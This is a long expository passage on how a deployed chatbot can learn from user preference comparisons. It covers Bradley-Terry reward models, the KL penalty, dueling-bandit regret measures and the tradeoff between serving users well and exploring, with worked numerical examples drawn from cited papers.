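# Balancing good answers and informative feedback when a deployed language model learns from its users

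## What a model learning from its users has to do at once

A chatbot is a large language model that has been trained further so that the text it generates is useful as answers. Much of this further training uses people's preferences. A person sees two answers to the same prompt (whatever the user typed) and says which is better, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its best-known form, paid raters compare the answers, and the training ends before the model is released. But a released model answers prompts from far more people than any company could hire, and the developer can keep learning from what those people think of the answers.

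The user wants a good answer now. The developer wants that too, but also wants feedback that improves later answers, and these goals can conflict. When the model already has a solid answer that users nearly always choose, the developer learns almost nothing from showing it again. A more unusual answer might turn out better for thousands of later users, or it might waste this user's time. Showing the answer that currently looks best is called *exploitation*, and showing an answer partly to learn from the feedback on it is called *exploration*. According to the course slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, pure exploitation can miss a better option forever, while pure exploration wastes effort on poor ones.

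### One turn of the loop

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) reproduce an example from ChatGPT in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*. A user wants a script for a readiness check in Kubernetes (software for running programs across many servers), and the check must return 0 on success. ChatGPT shows two answers with a prompt for the user to pick the one they prefer.

The cycle behind such a screen runs roughly as follows. A user sends a prompt, and the model generates several candidate answers, which differ because generation involves chance. The system shows the user two of them, the user clicks one, and the system stores the prompt, the winner and the loser. Training software uses that record to revise an estimate of what people like, and revises the language model to produce more of it. The revised model answers the next prompt.

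*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes nearly the same sequence for "online" RLHF, where the data grow while the model changes, but its two answers are random samples from the current model. Stanford's version generates several candidates and selects a pair from them. In this selection step, a developer can balance how good the answers are against how informative they are.

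Real products follow this loop less neatly. Google tells users of its developer site, AI Studio, that they might "occasionally" see two responses side by side, so most prompts there presumably get only one. Users who see a single answer may still rate it or complain in the next message, or they may say nothing. Choices can also arrive late, and *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) notes that standard algorithms for this problem assume they are visible immediately. Developers also differ in how quickly they act on feedback. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that updates its models incrementally as choices arrive, whereas, according to Liu and colleagues, much of the earlier work gathered large batches and repeated the loop only a few times.

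### Turning choices into rewards

*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) gives the usual reason for asking users to choose between two answers rather than score each out of ten: choosing is easier and gives a steadier signal, while scores are noisy and one person may give a 7 where another gives a 5.

The choice still has to become a number before software can train on it. That number is the *reward* of an answer, meaning how good the answer is to the person judging it. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

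P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y and y′ are the two answers, r gives the reward of each, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being picked. If the better answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%. A difference of 2 raises it to 88%, and a difference of 3 to 95%. So the formula allows for people picking the worse answer fairly often, and treats those choices as noise.

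Nobody observes the reward r directly, so the developer trains a *reward model*, a second learned model, to predict the reward of an answer to a prompt. The developer adjusts this model until its predictions make the recorded choices likely. For each record, the training penalty is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), calculated with the predicted rewards. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model scores the winner 2 higher than the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores the loser 2 higher.

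The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward leaves every predicted choice the same. A user who picks the less bad of two bad answers can therefore leave the same record as one who picks the better of two excellent answers. Deb and colleagues note that the overall reward level can stay uncertain no matter how much comparison data arrives. The developer of a live product who looks only at the choices can learn which answers are better without learning whether users are being well served.

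The formula also assumes that one number per answer is enough, which can fail when users disagree. Stanford's slides give an example with pizza toppings. One group ranks pepperoni over mushroom over Hawaiian, a second ranks mushroom over Hawaiian over pepperoni, and a third ranks Hawaiian over pepperoni over mushroom. If the groups are the same size, pepperoni beats mushroom, mushroom beats Hawaiian, and Hawaiian beats pepperoni, each by two to one. No set of three numbers can reproduce these results. Most work on learning from comparisons still uses Bradley-Terry, partly because it is convenient.

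### Updating the model

The developer then uses the reward model to change the language model so that answers with high predicted reward become more probable. Researchers call the language model the *policy* here because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt.

*On-policy data* is feedback on answers that the model's current version produced. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists two main challenges with preference data: the need for it to be on-policy, and the cost and complexity of collecting it. A deployed model has an advantage with the first, because users react to whatever the current version writes. The data become outdated only if the developer waits too long to use them.

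There is also a danger in trusting the reward model too far. It has learned from particular kinds of answers and may be badly wrong about others, and a policy that training pushes hard toward high predicted reward can end up producing exactly the answers on which the reward model errs. So developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from a *reference model*, typically the version from before preference training. The quantity to maximise becomes

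average predicted reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The second term is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single answer, it is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable is penalized by about 0.23 units of reward.

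The penalty protects users from some bad answers, but it also keeps the policy near the answers it already gave, which limits how much we can learn about different ones. Liu and colleagues observe that RLHF has performance guarantees only if the preference data adequately cover what the best policy would produce, which is why practitioners collect new answers from the improved model.

### Counting what learning costs

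Mathematicians study this loop as a *contextual dueling bandit*. In the original bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payouts and can learn about a machine only by spending a coin on it. In the dueling version, the gambler picks two machines each time and learns only which of them won. "Contextual" means that each round comes with information that affects which machine is best. For a chatbot, the prompt is the context and the possible answers are the machines.

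The cost of learning is *regret*, the reward lost compared with always showing the best answer. Liu and colleagues and Deb and colleagues both use the *average regret* of a comparison:

average regret = r(best) − (r(y) + r(y′)) / 2

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: A with reward 3, B with reward 2 and C with reward 0. The table also gives the *weak regret*, which counts the loss from the better of the two answers shown.

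| Pair shown | Average regret | Weak regret | Chance that the first answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0 | 73% |
| A and C | 1.5 | 0 | 95% |
| B and C | 2 | 1 | 88% |

The first row has no regret, but it is useless for learning because, as Deb and colleagues note, comparing an answer with itself produces a fair coin flip. To learn from a comparison, the system has to show two different answers, and unless they tie for best, at least one falls short. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) study a chatbot that shows two answers in different styles to every question. Even a system with perfect knowledge of the user would incur regret equal to the gap between the best style and the second best every time, so they subtract that unavoidable amount before judging a method.

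Sources define regret differently. Puech and colleagues add up the shortfalls of both answers and call the sum "strong regret". It is twice the average regret on the same reward scale (1 instead of 0.5 for A and B). Stanford's slides use "strong regret" for the shortfall of the worse answer alone. Liu and colleagues start with a definition based on probabilities: the chance that the best answer beats y, plus the chance that it beats y′, minus 1, which gives 0.23 for A and B. All these measures are zero when both answers are the best one, but their sizes are not comparable across papers.

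Whether average or weak regret is the fairer measure depends on how people use the two answers. Weak regret fits someone who takes A and ignores C, because they have lost nothing. If they have to read both to find the good one, they have lost time, and average regret comes closer to measuring that. Either way, B and C is a bad pair to show anyone. Deb and colleagues argue that a person who keeps getting two unhelpful answers has little reason to keep trusting the system, however much the developer learns from the clicks.

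*Cumulative regret* is the total loss over all rounds. *Simple regret* is how far the final policy falls short of the best one, regardless of losses during learning. The two measures can rank the same systems differently. Suppose a cautious system loses 0.2 of reward on every prompt and never improves, while a bold one tries many strange answers, losing 1.0 per prompt for the first 1,000 prompts and 0.05 per prompt after that. The bold system ends with lower simple regret, 0.05 against 0.2. Which system has lower cumulative regret depends on how many prompts are counted. After 1,000 prompts, the bold system has lost 1,000 and the cautious one 200. Their totals are equal at about 6,300 prompts, and by 10,000 the bold system has lost 1,450 and the cautious one 2,000.

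So a model can explore and still minimise cumulative regret, provided that exploring improves later answers enough to make up for the bad ones within the period being measured. But the total doesn't show how the harm and benefit were distributed among users. The first 1,000 users got the bad answers, and mostly other people got the benefit.

### Serving users and paying raters

Liu and colleagues use this difference to separate two settings in which someone reads two answers and picks one. When a company serves an application to users and keeps aligning it with their preferences, the setting is what bandit researchers call "explore and exploit". The goal is to minimise cumulative regret, because every answer goes to someone who asked for it. When a company pays annotators, the setting is *best-arm identification*, where the goal is to find the best option in as few trials as possible. The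 quality of the answers shown along the way doesn't matter, as long as the comparisons help. Liu and colleagues' algorithm therefore picks the second answer by a different rule in each setting.

Users also judge answers to their own questions, while a rater usually judges answers to somebody else's prompt and has to imagine wanting them. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) asks raters to choose the response they would prefer to get from the chatbot and to mark their preference on a scale from 1 to 8, where 4 and 5 are for near-ties. This gives more detail than a user's single click, and the rater can take as long as the job pays for, but the user knows what the question was for. It isn't obvious which of them gives the better label, and it probably varies with the kind of question.

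When a model learns from paid raters, a bad answer takes up some of a rater's paid time and costs the developer one annotation fee. A user who gets a bad answer may not get the help they came for. The expense of using raters comes from the number of labels, which can be large. Mehta, Neopane and colleagues (2023) note in *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* that the work on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, used 40 labellers and more than 100,000 examples. Raters judge every comparison they are given, whereas users give feedback only when the product asks and they choose to respond.

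The two settings also need different measures of success. Liu and colleagues use a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats a baseline's. For serving users, they average it over the answers shown during learning. For paid labelling, they periodically test the latest model on held-out prompts. They focus mostly on paid labelling because crowdsourcing seems to them to be the main scenario for most practitioners, so they provide less evidence about deployed models.

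The settings are harder to separate in a company than in theory, because a firm with a live product cares about both today's answers and the next version of its model. Cumulative regret can cover both if it is counted over a period long enough to include the next version's users, but someone has to choose that period.

### Who chooses the prompts

A training team can also choose which prompts the raters see, and Mehta and colleagues build their method on this freedom. In the standard online problem, contexts come from a distribution the learner doesn't control. During labelling, the team can pick both the prompts and the answers, and it cares only about how well the policy performs afterwards, not how good those answers are. Mehta and colleagues observe that most RLHF projects instead sample prompts uniformly from a set meant to represent later use.

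To find the prompt with the most uncertainty, their method computes an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of how well the best answer to each prompt could do, and selects the prompt where the two are furthest apart. It then compares the answer that has the highest optimistic estimate with one picked uniformly at random. Mehta and colleagues measure success by the final policy's shortfall on its worst prompt. They prove a bound on that shortfall which, for simple reward functions, shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. In a simulation with artificial reward functions, where each method started from 25 random comparisons and continued to 500, choosing the prompts worked better than choosing only the answers or choosing everything at random.

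A random opponent would not suit a model serving customers, because for a language model it would be a random string of text. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023), the longer paper on the same idea, therefore draws the opponent from the model as it stood before preference training. The method also works in batches, fetching many more prompts than needed, scoring each for uncertainty, and sending only those with the highest scores for labelling. Across four datasets and three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, it mostly did better than uniform sampling, especially later in training, with a gain of over 13% in the headline result. However, another language model supplied the preferences, and Mehta and colleagues describe their results as somewhat noisy, with too few repeated runs to narrow the error. The experiments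 make it plausible that choosing prompts reduces the number of labels needed, but they are weak evidence of how large the reduction is.

A deployed system can't do any of this. If it is uncertain about tax law and nobody asks about tax law, it stays uncertain. The developer has only a weaker form of the same control, which is to choose which of the arriving prompts get a second answer and a request to compare. The developer also can't pick the judges, whereas a training team can send a comparison to whichever annotators know the subject. A statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this choice of annotators as part of designing the data collection.

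In exchange, the deployed system learns from the actual mix of prompts its users send, which a training team would have to guess. Cumulative regret weights each kind of prompt by how often it comes up, while Mehta and colleagues' measure depends only on the worst prompt, however rare. A model that answers everyday questions well but fails on a medical question that comes up once a month could therefore do well on cumulative regret and badly on theirs.

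## What theory proves about earning reward and learning together

Suppose a chatbot shows each user two answers and can write each one in style A or style B. The developer knows that A's reward is 1. B is new, and the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that its reward is 2 and a 60% chance that it is 0, so its expected reward is 0.8. A system built to serve only the next user would show two A answers. Showing one of each allows a comparison but lowers the expected average reward from 1 to 0.9.

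Under the Bradley-Terry model, a user picks B over A with probability 0.731 if B is good and 0.269 if B is bad. The chance of a vote for B is therefore 0.4 × 0.731 + 0.6 × 0.269 = 0.454. After such a vote, Bayes' rule gives B a 0.4 × 0.731 / 0.454 = 64% chance of being good. B's expected reward is then 1.29, above A's, so the system switches to B. A vote for A lowers the chance that B is good to about 20%, and the system stays with A. Later users gain only if the vote goes to B, in which case they gain 0.29 each on average. The expected gain is therefore 0.454 × 0.29, or about 0.13, for each later user with the same tastes.

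With a paid rater in place of the user, the cost in reward is zero, though the developer still pays the rater's fee.

| Later users | Net gain if a user makes the comparison | Net gain if a paid rater makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| 10 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| 1,000 | +131 | +131 |

The gain from a single later user is enough to make up for the reward lost in collecting the vote, and with a thousand later users the loss is negligible. But one vote is weak evidence. There is an 11% chance that B is good but loses the vote, and a 16% chance that B is bad but wins it. If the developer knew B's reward for certain, the gain would be 0.4 per later user, and one vote provides only a third of that.

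The number of later users matters more after a vote for A. Showing B again would now lower the expected reward by 0.30, and one vote for B would only bring its chance of being good back to 40%, which is too low to justify switching. A single extra comparison is therefore worth nothing, because the system would need two votes for B in a row. It could show B once more, and then a second time if the first vote goes to B. This plan loses 0.34 in reward on average and gains 0.047 for each later user, so it is worthwhile only if at least eight users come afterwards. A common question will have that many. If only two people ask a question each year, a system that serves users should drop B, whereas a training team with cheap raters could keep testing it.

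### Learning from comparisons

Some of this would be easier if users rated each answer with a number. A system that had switched to B could show B to everyone, and if the switch was a mistake, low ratings would soon reveal it. In an ordinary bandit problem, exploiting an option always provides some information about it.

When users compare two answers, a system learns nothing from showing its favoured answer against itself, because the vote is a coin flip. After the first vote for B, there is still a 36% chance that B is the bad style, and a system that then shows only B will never find out. It has to accept some regret even to check the answer it already favours.

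Some regret is unavoidable. *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) cites a lower bound from earlier work showing that, in the worst case, the number of comparisons that include anything other than the best option must grow at least in proportion to N log T, where N is the number of options and T is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since log T only doubles when T goes from a thousand to a million. A good algorithm can have "sub-linear" regret, meaning that its total regret grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) points out that such an algorithm eventually shows only the best option, as both options in a comparison. Its regret per comparison then shrinks toward zero, and so does the amount it learns from each comparison.

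Earning reward and learning conflict less when there are many different answers to choose from. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information one vote carries about the difference between two rewards is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first answer wins. This is 0.25 for two different answers of equal reward, 0.20 when their rewards differ by 1, and 0.05 when they differ by 3. By this measure, comparing two different answers that are both nearly the best is informative and gives up little reward, while comparing the best answer with a terrible one gives up the most reward for the least information. But the system doesn't know in advance which answers are nearly the best.

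### Why low regret slows the final choice

The best-known proof of a conflict between earning reward and learning concerns the ordinary bandit problem, where the learner tries one option at a time and sees a numeric reward. In *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) separate the options a learner tries from the option it recommends at the end. In a trial for a severe disease, the patients being tested are also being treated, so cumulative regret matters. A company testing formulas for a skin cream cares about the cream it will sell, and testing a poor formula costs no more than testing a good one. Users of a live chatbot are like the patients, and paid raters are like the people who test the cream.

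Suppose an algorithm guarantees that its expected cumulative regret after n rounds is at most a constant times ε(n), whatever the options' success rates happen to be. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, for any set of at least three options with different success rates, all below 100%, there is some ordering of the options for which

expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) × e^(−D·ε(n))

Here Δ is the gap between the best option and the next best, and D is a constant that depends on the problem. The ordering excludes lucky guesses, since an algorithm that always picks option 1 does perfectly whenever option 1 is best.

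The smaller ε(n) is, the larger the right-hand side. The best algorithms for cumulative regret have ε(n) = log n, so the bound becomes (Δ/2) × n^(−D), which falls only as a power of n. An algorithm that gives every option an equal share of trials has cumulative regret proportional to n, but its simple regret can fall exponentially. Doubling the number of rounds squares an exponential factor, taking it from 0.01 to 0.0001, while a factor that falls as 1/n only goes from 0.01 to 0.005.

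The proof relies on the possibility of bad luck. Suppose the best option succeeds half the time but happens to fail on every early trial. It then looks like a worthless option, which an algorithm with low cumulative regret must rarely try. After 10,000 rounds, the algorithm may have tried the best option on the order of log(10,000) times, or about nine. The probability that all nine trials fail is about 0.2%. An algorithm that divides 10,000 rounds equally among three options tries each more than 3,300 times, and the chance that the best option fails every time is practically zero.

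This is less of an obstacle for a deployed chatbot than it sounds, because low cumulative regret also guarantees a fairly good final choice. Bubeck and colleagues note that if the learner recommends an option at random, in proportion to how often it tried each one, the expected simple regret is the cumulative regret divided by the number of rounds, n. A system that lost 50 in total over 10,000 rounds would end up with an option that falls short by 0.005 on average. A more careful search might reduce this to a millionth, but users would not notice the difference. The theorem also describes what happens when n is large. For small and moderate n, Bubeck and colleagues show that algorithms designed for low cumulative regret can make better final choices than algorithms whose simple regret shrinks exponentially.

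The proof doesn't cover comparisons, but its reasoning seems to carry over, because a system that rarely shows an answer it rates as bad will be slow to notice if that rating is wrong, whether users give votes or scores.

### Thompson sampling and the last few percent

The same slowness affects Thompson sampling, a popular method that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, explains why it does badly at identifying the best option. Once the algorithm gives one option a 95% chance of being best, it tries the others only about once in 20 rounds, so the evidence about them needed to raise the 95% to 99% arrives very slowly. Russo proves that the remaining probability of error falls polynomially under Thompson sampling, even though an exponential fall is possible.

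His remedy is *top-two Thompson sampling*. The algorithm draws an option as before, and half the time it tries that one. The other half, it keeps drawing until a different option comes up and tries that. The split can be tuned, but even without tuning, the exponent that governs how fast the error shrinks is at least half the best possible.

Russo tested this in a simulation with five options that succeeded 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. Ordinary Thompson sampling reached low levels of confidence as fast as the top-two version, but it needed over 60% more trials to reach 95% confidence and over 250% more to reach 99%. It was so slow to reach 99.9% that Russo left it out of that test.

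Giving every option an equal share of trials was inefficient too. Russo's top-two methods could reach the same confidence with fewer than half as many trials, because they spent few on obviously poor options. About half of the trials went to the best option and most of the rest to the second best, since a 40% success rate is much harder to tell from 50% than a 10% rate is. The average success rate during learning must therefore have been only a little below 45%, compared with 30% for equal shares. So a method designed purely for learning can treat people fairly well while it learns. But unlike ordinary Thompson sampling, it keeps giving half of them an option other than the best for as long as it runs.

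How much this matters to a developer depends on whether 95% confidence is enough. It probably is when a wrong choice of style would do users little harm, but it may not be when the choice will be fixed for a year and affect millions of conversations.

### Putting both aims into one objective

Some researchers write both aims into a single objective. The first example comes from educational games, where the designer wants to learn which teaching methods work but will lose players who have a bad time. Erraqabi, Lazaric and colleagues (2017), in *Trading off Rewards and Errors in Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose maximising

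w × (average reward) − (1 − w) × (average estimation error)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. The error for each option is σ/√λ, where σ is the standard deviation of its rewards and λ is its share of the trials. Suppose two options have average rewards of 1 and 2 and the same standard deviation, 1. With w = 0, the best split is 50/50. With w = 0.5, the better option gets about 69% of the trials, and with w = 0.9 it gets about 91%. For any w below 1, the worse option keeps a fixed share forever, so the reward lost keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds. A designer who finds w hard to set can instead specify a required accuracy and earn as much reward as it permits, which comes to the same thing.

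The best split depends on averages and standard deviations that are unknown at the start. ForcingBalance, an algorithm by Erraqabi and colleagues, first tries any option that has had fewer than about √t trials by round t, which means at least 100 trials each by round 10,000. Once every option has enough trials, it computes the best split from its current estimates and picks the option furthest below its intended share. In the long run, its shortfall from the best possible split shrinks as quickly as the known rates for pursuing either aim alone. Erraqabi and colleagues conclude that balancing the aims is not fundamentally harder than pursuing one. This conclusion is about how hard it is to find the best compromise, which still earns less reward than pursuing reward alone.

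Erraqabi and colleagues tested the algorithm with data from an earlier experiment in Treefrog Treasure, a game about fractions. The experiment had given each of 34,197 players one of 64 versions of an opening exercise. They measured how many exercises each player solved afterwards, built a simulation from these data, and ran each method 100 times for 25,000 rounds. The table shows the results with w = 0.95. UCB (*upper confidence bound*) is a standard low-regret method that tries the option with the highest optimistic estimate. GAFS-MAX is designed only to produce accurate estimates.

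| Method | Average reward, relative to the best version | Estimation error | Average error in ranking the 64 versions, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 97.1% | 11.0 | 8.6 |
| ForcingBalance | 94.2% | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| GAFS-MAX | 91.8% | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Equal shares | 91.7% | 5.9 | 5.3 |

ForcingBalance recovered nearly half of the reward that equal shares lost relative to UCB, and gave up only about a sixth of equal shares' advantage in accuracy. That is a good tradeoff, but exploration sacrificed little reward here because players did almost as well with a random version as with the best one. The results don't show what would happen if some of the options were awful.

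A developer who can stop testing has another way to combine the aims. In an A/B test, a company gives each user one of two versions of a product until it is confident which is better, and then keeps the winner. Degenne, Nedelec and colleagues modify UCB for A/B tests in *Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification* (2018). Each version has an average result and a margin of uncertainty, which shrinks as more users try that version. The algorithm gives the next user the version with the higher value of average + α × margin, and stops when the two ranges, average ± margin, no longer overlap.

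With α = 1, this is ordinary UCB, which has low regret but isn't guaranteed to decide by any particular time. It shows the version that looks worse so rarely that the ranges may never separate. A higher α means showing that version more often. With α = 2, the version that looks better gets at most roughly nine times as many users as the other before the test ends, which is enough to guarantee a decision, but Degenne and colleagues' upper bound on regret is 2.25 times as high as with α = 1. With a very large α, the algorithm alternates between the versions, and the bound is four times as high as with α = 1.

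These are upper bounds and may exaggerate the differences. With a sharper stopping rule, the bound for a plain equal split is only twice that of UCB. In Degenne and colleagues' simulations with two versions, a small α did give lower regret than the equal split, but it took longer to decide. With only two options, then, deciding quickly need not add much regret, and that regret stops accumulating once the test is over.

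### What it costs to know the size of a difference

Sometimes a developer needs to know how much better one option is, not just which one is better, for example when style B needs twice as much computing power as style A. *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* (Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2023) studies this problem and looks for *Pareto optimal* designs, where neither the reward earned nor the accuracy of the estimated difference can improve without harming the other.

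Their main result concerns the error in the estimated gap between two options and the cumulative regret of the experiment. In Simchi-Levi and Wang's online appendix to the later journal version, they prove that for any method, the worst case of

error × √(cumulative regret)

can't fall below a fixed constant, however long the experiment runs. Someone working at this limit who wants to halve the error has to accept four times as much regret.

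They also give an algorithm that reaches the limit, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. It first tries both options until one is clearly worse. It then mostly uses the better one, but at round t it tries the other with probability proportional to 1/t^α, where α is a setting between 0 and 1 (unrelated to Degenne and colleagues' α). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, α = 0 gives a regret of about 10,000 and an error of about 0.01. With α = 0.5, the regret is about 100 and the error about 0.1. With α = 1, the regret and the guaranteed error are both about 1, and that guarantee is useless if rewards lie between −1 and 1.

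Actual errors can be much smaller than the guarantee. Simchi-Levi and Wang simulated two options whose rewards differed by 1.6 on average. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average estimate was within 1% of the truth even with α = 1. But the estimates from individual repetitions varied more as α rose, which matters because a company runs its experiment only once. A conventional randomised trial gave the most reliable estimates but also the highest regret.

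The journal version of *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* extends the method to experiments that must run in a small number of batches. Clinical trials motivated this extension, but a developer who retrains a model every few weeks faces a similar restriction.

All these methods assume that each trial produces a numeric reward for one option. If users compared two answers instead, the developer would have to decide how often to show a second, probably worse answer beside the best one. A probability that shrinks over time, as in Simchi-Levi and Wang's algorithm, is a natural candidate, although their proofs don't cover comparisons.

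### Users who read two answers and use one

So far, a poor second answer has counted as a loss even when the first was excellent. Weak regret ignores the worse answer, so it is never higher than average regret, and any upper bound on average regret also applies to weak regret.

What a system can achieve depends on whether it is judged by *weak regret* or *strong regret*. Chen and Frazier use a simple version in which each comparison has a regret of either 0 or 1. Weak regret is 0 if the best option is one of the two shown, and strong regret is 0 only if it fills both places. They argue that weak regret suits an app that recommends restaurants, because a customer who sees her favourite on the list loses nothing from the others. Strong regret suits a test that mixes two search engines' results on one page, since every result from the worse engine takes the place of a better one.

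The Winner Stays algorithm compares two options repeatedly until one is far enough ahead. The winner becomes the incumbent and faces an option that hasn't yet been compared in that round, until every option has had a turn. The overall winner carries its lead into the next round, where it becomes harder to unseat. If the better option in any pair wins at least 73% of the time, the chance that a weaker option is still the incumbent against a stronger one in the fifth round or later is under 1%.

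Chen and Frazier prove that the total expected weak regret of this algorithm stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, while strong regret must keep growing with log T. Weak regret can stay bounded because, once the best option holds the first place, every challenger in the second place brings new information without adding weak regret. Exploring then no longer conflicts with serving the user.

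But the fixed limit can be very high. For ten options in a consistent order, where the better option in any pair wins at least 73% of the time, Chen and Frazier's formula gives a limit of about 2,700 comparisons that leave out the best option. If some pairs are as close as 55% to 45%, the limit rises to about 11 million. This is an upper bound, and the real losses may be far smaller. The formula also counts every comparison without the best option as a full loss, which is harsh when another option is almost as good.

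Unlike the restaurant customer or the person searching, a chatbot user reads both answers and uses one. Her reward therefore depends on how well she can tell them apart. For the two-style example, the table gives her expected reward when she sees A and B, compared with the reward of 1 from seeing A twice.

| How the user chooses | Expected reward | Difference from seeing A twice |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.90 | −0.10 |
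| With Bradley-Terry probabilities | 1.13 | +0.13 |
| Always the better answer | 1.40 | +0.40 |

Average regret is the right measure for a user who picks at random, and weak regret is right for one who never makes a mistake. A user who chooses as Bradley-Terry predicts falls between these two. She gains 0.13 from the comparison, the same as each later user, because she also ends up with whichever style won the vote. Her gain would be larger if some of her apparent mistakes reflected what she needed that day.

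Neither definition of regret includes the effort of reading a second answer. If that effort outweighs her gain of 0.13, she would have been better off with A alone. Comparing two one-line title suggestions takes a few seconds, but comparing two long programs properly could take more time than the task was worth. A fairer measure for her would add the effort of the extra reading to the shortfall of the answer she uses.

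By that measure, it makes sense to show the best answer known so far and use the second answer to explore, provided that users can tell which is better. A user can usually tell which of two birthday poems she likes better, but she may have no way of knowing which of two confident answers about the safe dose of a medicine is wrong. In the medical case, her choice is close to random, and average regret gives a better idea of the harm the second answer may do.

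## When little deliberate exploration is needed

Earning reward conflicts with learning because a system with low regret rarely tries the options it rates poorly. The conflict eases if the system ends up trying those options without deciding to explore. A *greedy* system always acts on its current best estimate and never chooses an answer just to learn from the feedback. It can still learn well if its users, or the randomness in a language model's output, provide enough variety.

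### Variety among users

Exploring is sometimes hard to justify. A doctor may think it unethical to give a patient the treatment that looks second best, and a poorly chosen advertisement can lose a customer permanently. Such cases motivate *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017), which studies a problem with two options and numeric rewards. A list of numbers x describes each user, and option i earns the reward x · wᵢ plus noise, where the weights wᵢ are unknown. The greedy algorithm estimates each option's weights from the users who received it, then gives the next user the option with the higher predicted reward.

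Suppose x is a single number, +1 for an expert and −1 for a beginner, and the two are equally common. If the system estimates that style A has the higher weight, experts get A and beginners get B. If it estimates the opposite, experts get B and beginners get A. Either way, half the users get each style, so the system keeps collecting evidence about both and can correct a mistake without giving anyone an answer that looked worse for them.

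Bastani and colleagues call the general requirement *covariate diversity*. There must be some λ₀ above zero such that, for every list of numbers u,

smallest eigenvalue of E[x xᵀ · 1{x · u ≥ 0}] ≥ λ₀

Here u is the difference between the two options' estimated weights, so users with x · u ≥ 0 would get the first option. E is the average over all users, and the indicator 1{…} leaves out those who would get the second option. The smallest eigenvalue is low if users who would get the first option are rare, or if their descriptions are close to zero in some direction. The condition therefore requires that, whatever the current estimates are, each option goes to enough users, of enough different kinds, to estimate all its weights. In the example with experts and beginners, λ₀ is 1/2.

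Under this condition and two more routine ones, Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's regret grows no faster than log T, where T is the number of rounds. No algorithm can achieve a better rate on this problem. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) also shows that when the data are diverse enough, the greedy algorithm almost matches the best regret rate any algorithm could achieve on the same problem, when regret is averaged over prior beliefs about the rewards.

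The condition fails in a very ordinary case, when each description also includes a number that is 1 for everybody, which lets one style be better for all users. If u is −1 for that number and 0 for the rest, then x · u = −1 for every user, so nobody gets the first option and the smallest eigenvalue is zero. In practice, a system that estimates A to be worse for both experts and beginners will stop showing A and never get the evidence needed to revise that estimate.

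For example, suppose B is known to help 60% of users, while A would help 80%. If the system tries A once, there is a 20% chance that the attempt fails. The estimate for A is then zero, so the system shows B forever and, on average, helps 2,000 fewer of every 10,000 users. Bastani and colleagues note that a greedy seller can get stuck on the wrong price in the same way.

Many improvements to a chatbot, such as making fewer factual errors, help nearly everyone, so a greedy system won't reliably find them just because its users vary. The theorem also covers only two options. With more, greedy learning succeeds only with some probability. Still, it often does well in practice. Bastani and colleagues cite a study by Bietti and colleagues (2018), in which a greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets.

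A developer usually can't tell in advance whether a product will be one of the exceptions. Bastani and colleagues' *Greedy-First* algorithm therefore starts greedy and tests statistically whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. If the test fails, it switches to a standard method that explores. The developer could also drop the neglected option at that point.

When users compare two answers, the answers have to differ for the feedback to be informative, so variety among users isn't enough. A language model can produce different answers by chance.

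### Randomness that the KL penalty preserves

Training a model toward high reward tends to concentrate its probability on a few answers, but the KL penalty limits this. Given an estimated reward r̂, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

policy(y) = reference(y) × e^(r̂(y)/β) / Z

where β is the weight of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, training can't multiply or divide an answer's probability by more than e^(1/β). With β = 1, every answer keeps at least 37% of its original probability. A system that wrongly rates a good answer as worthless will therefore go on producing it, and the feedback will correct the estimate.

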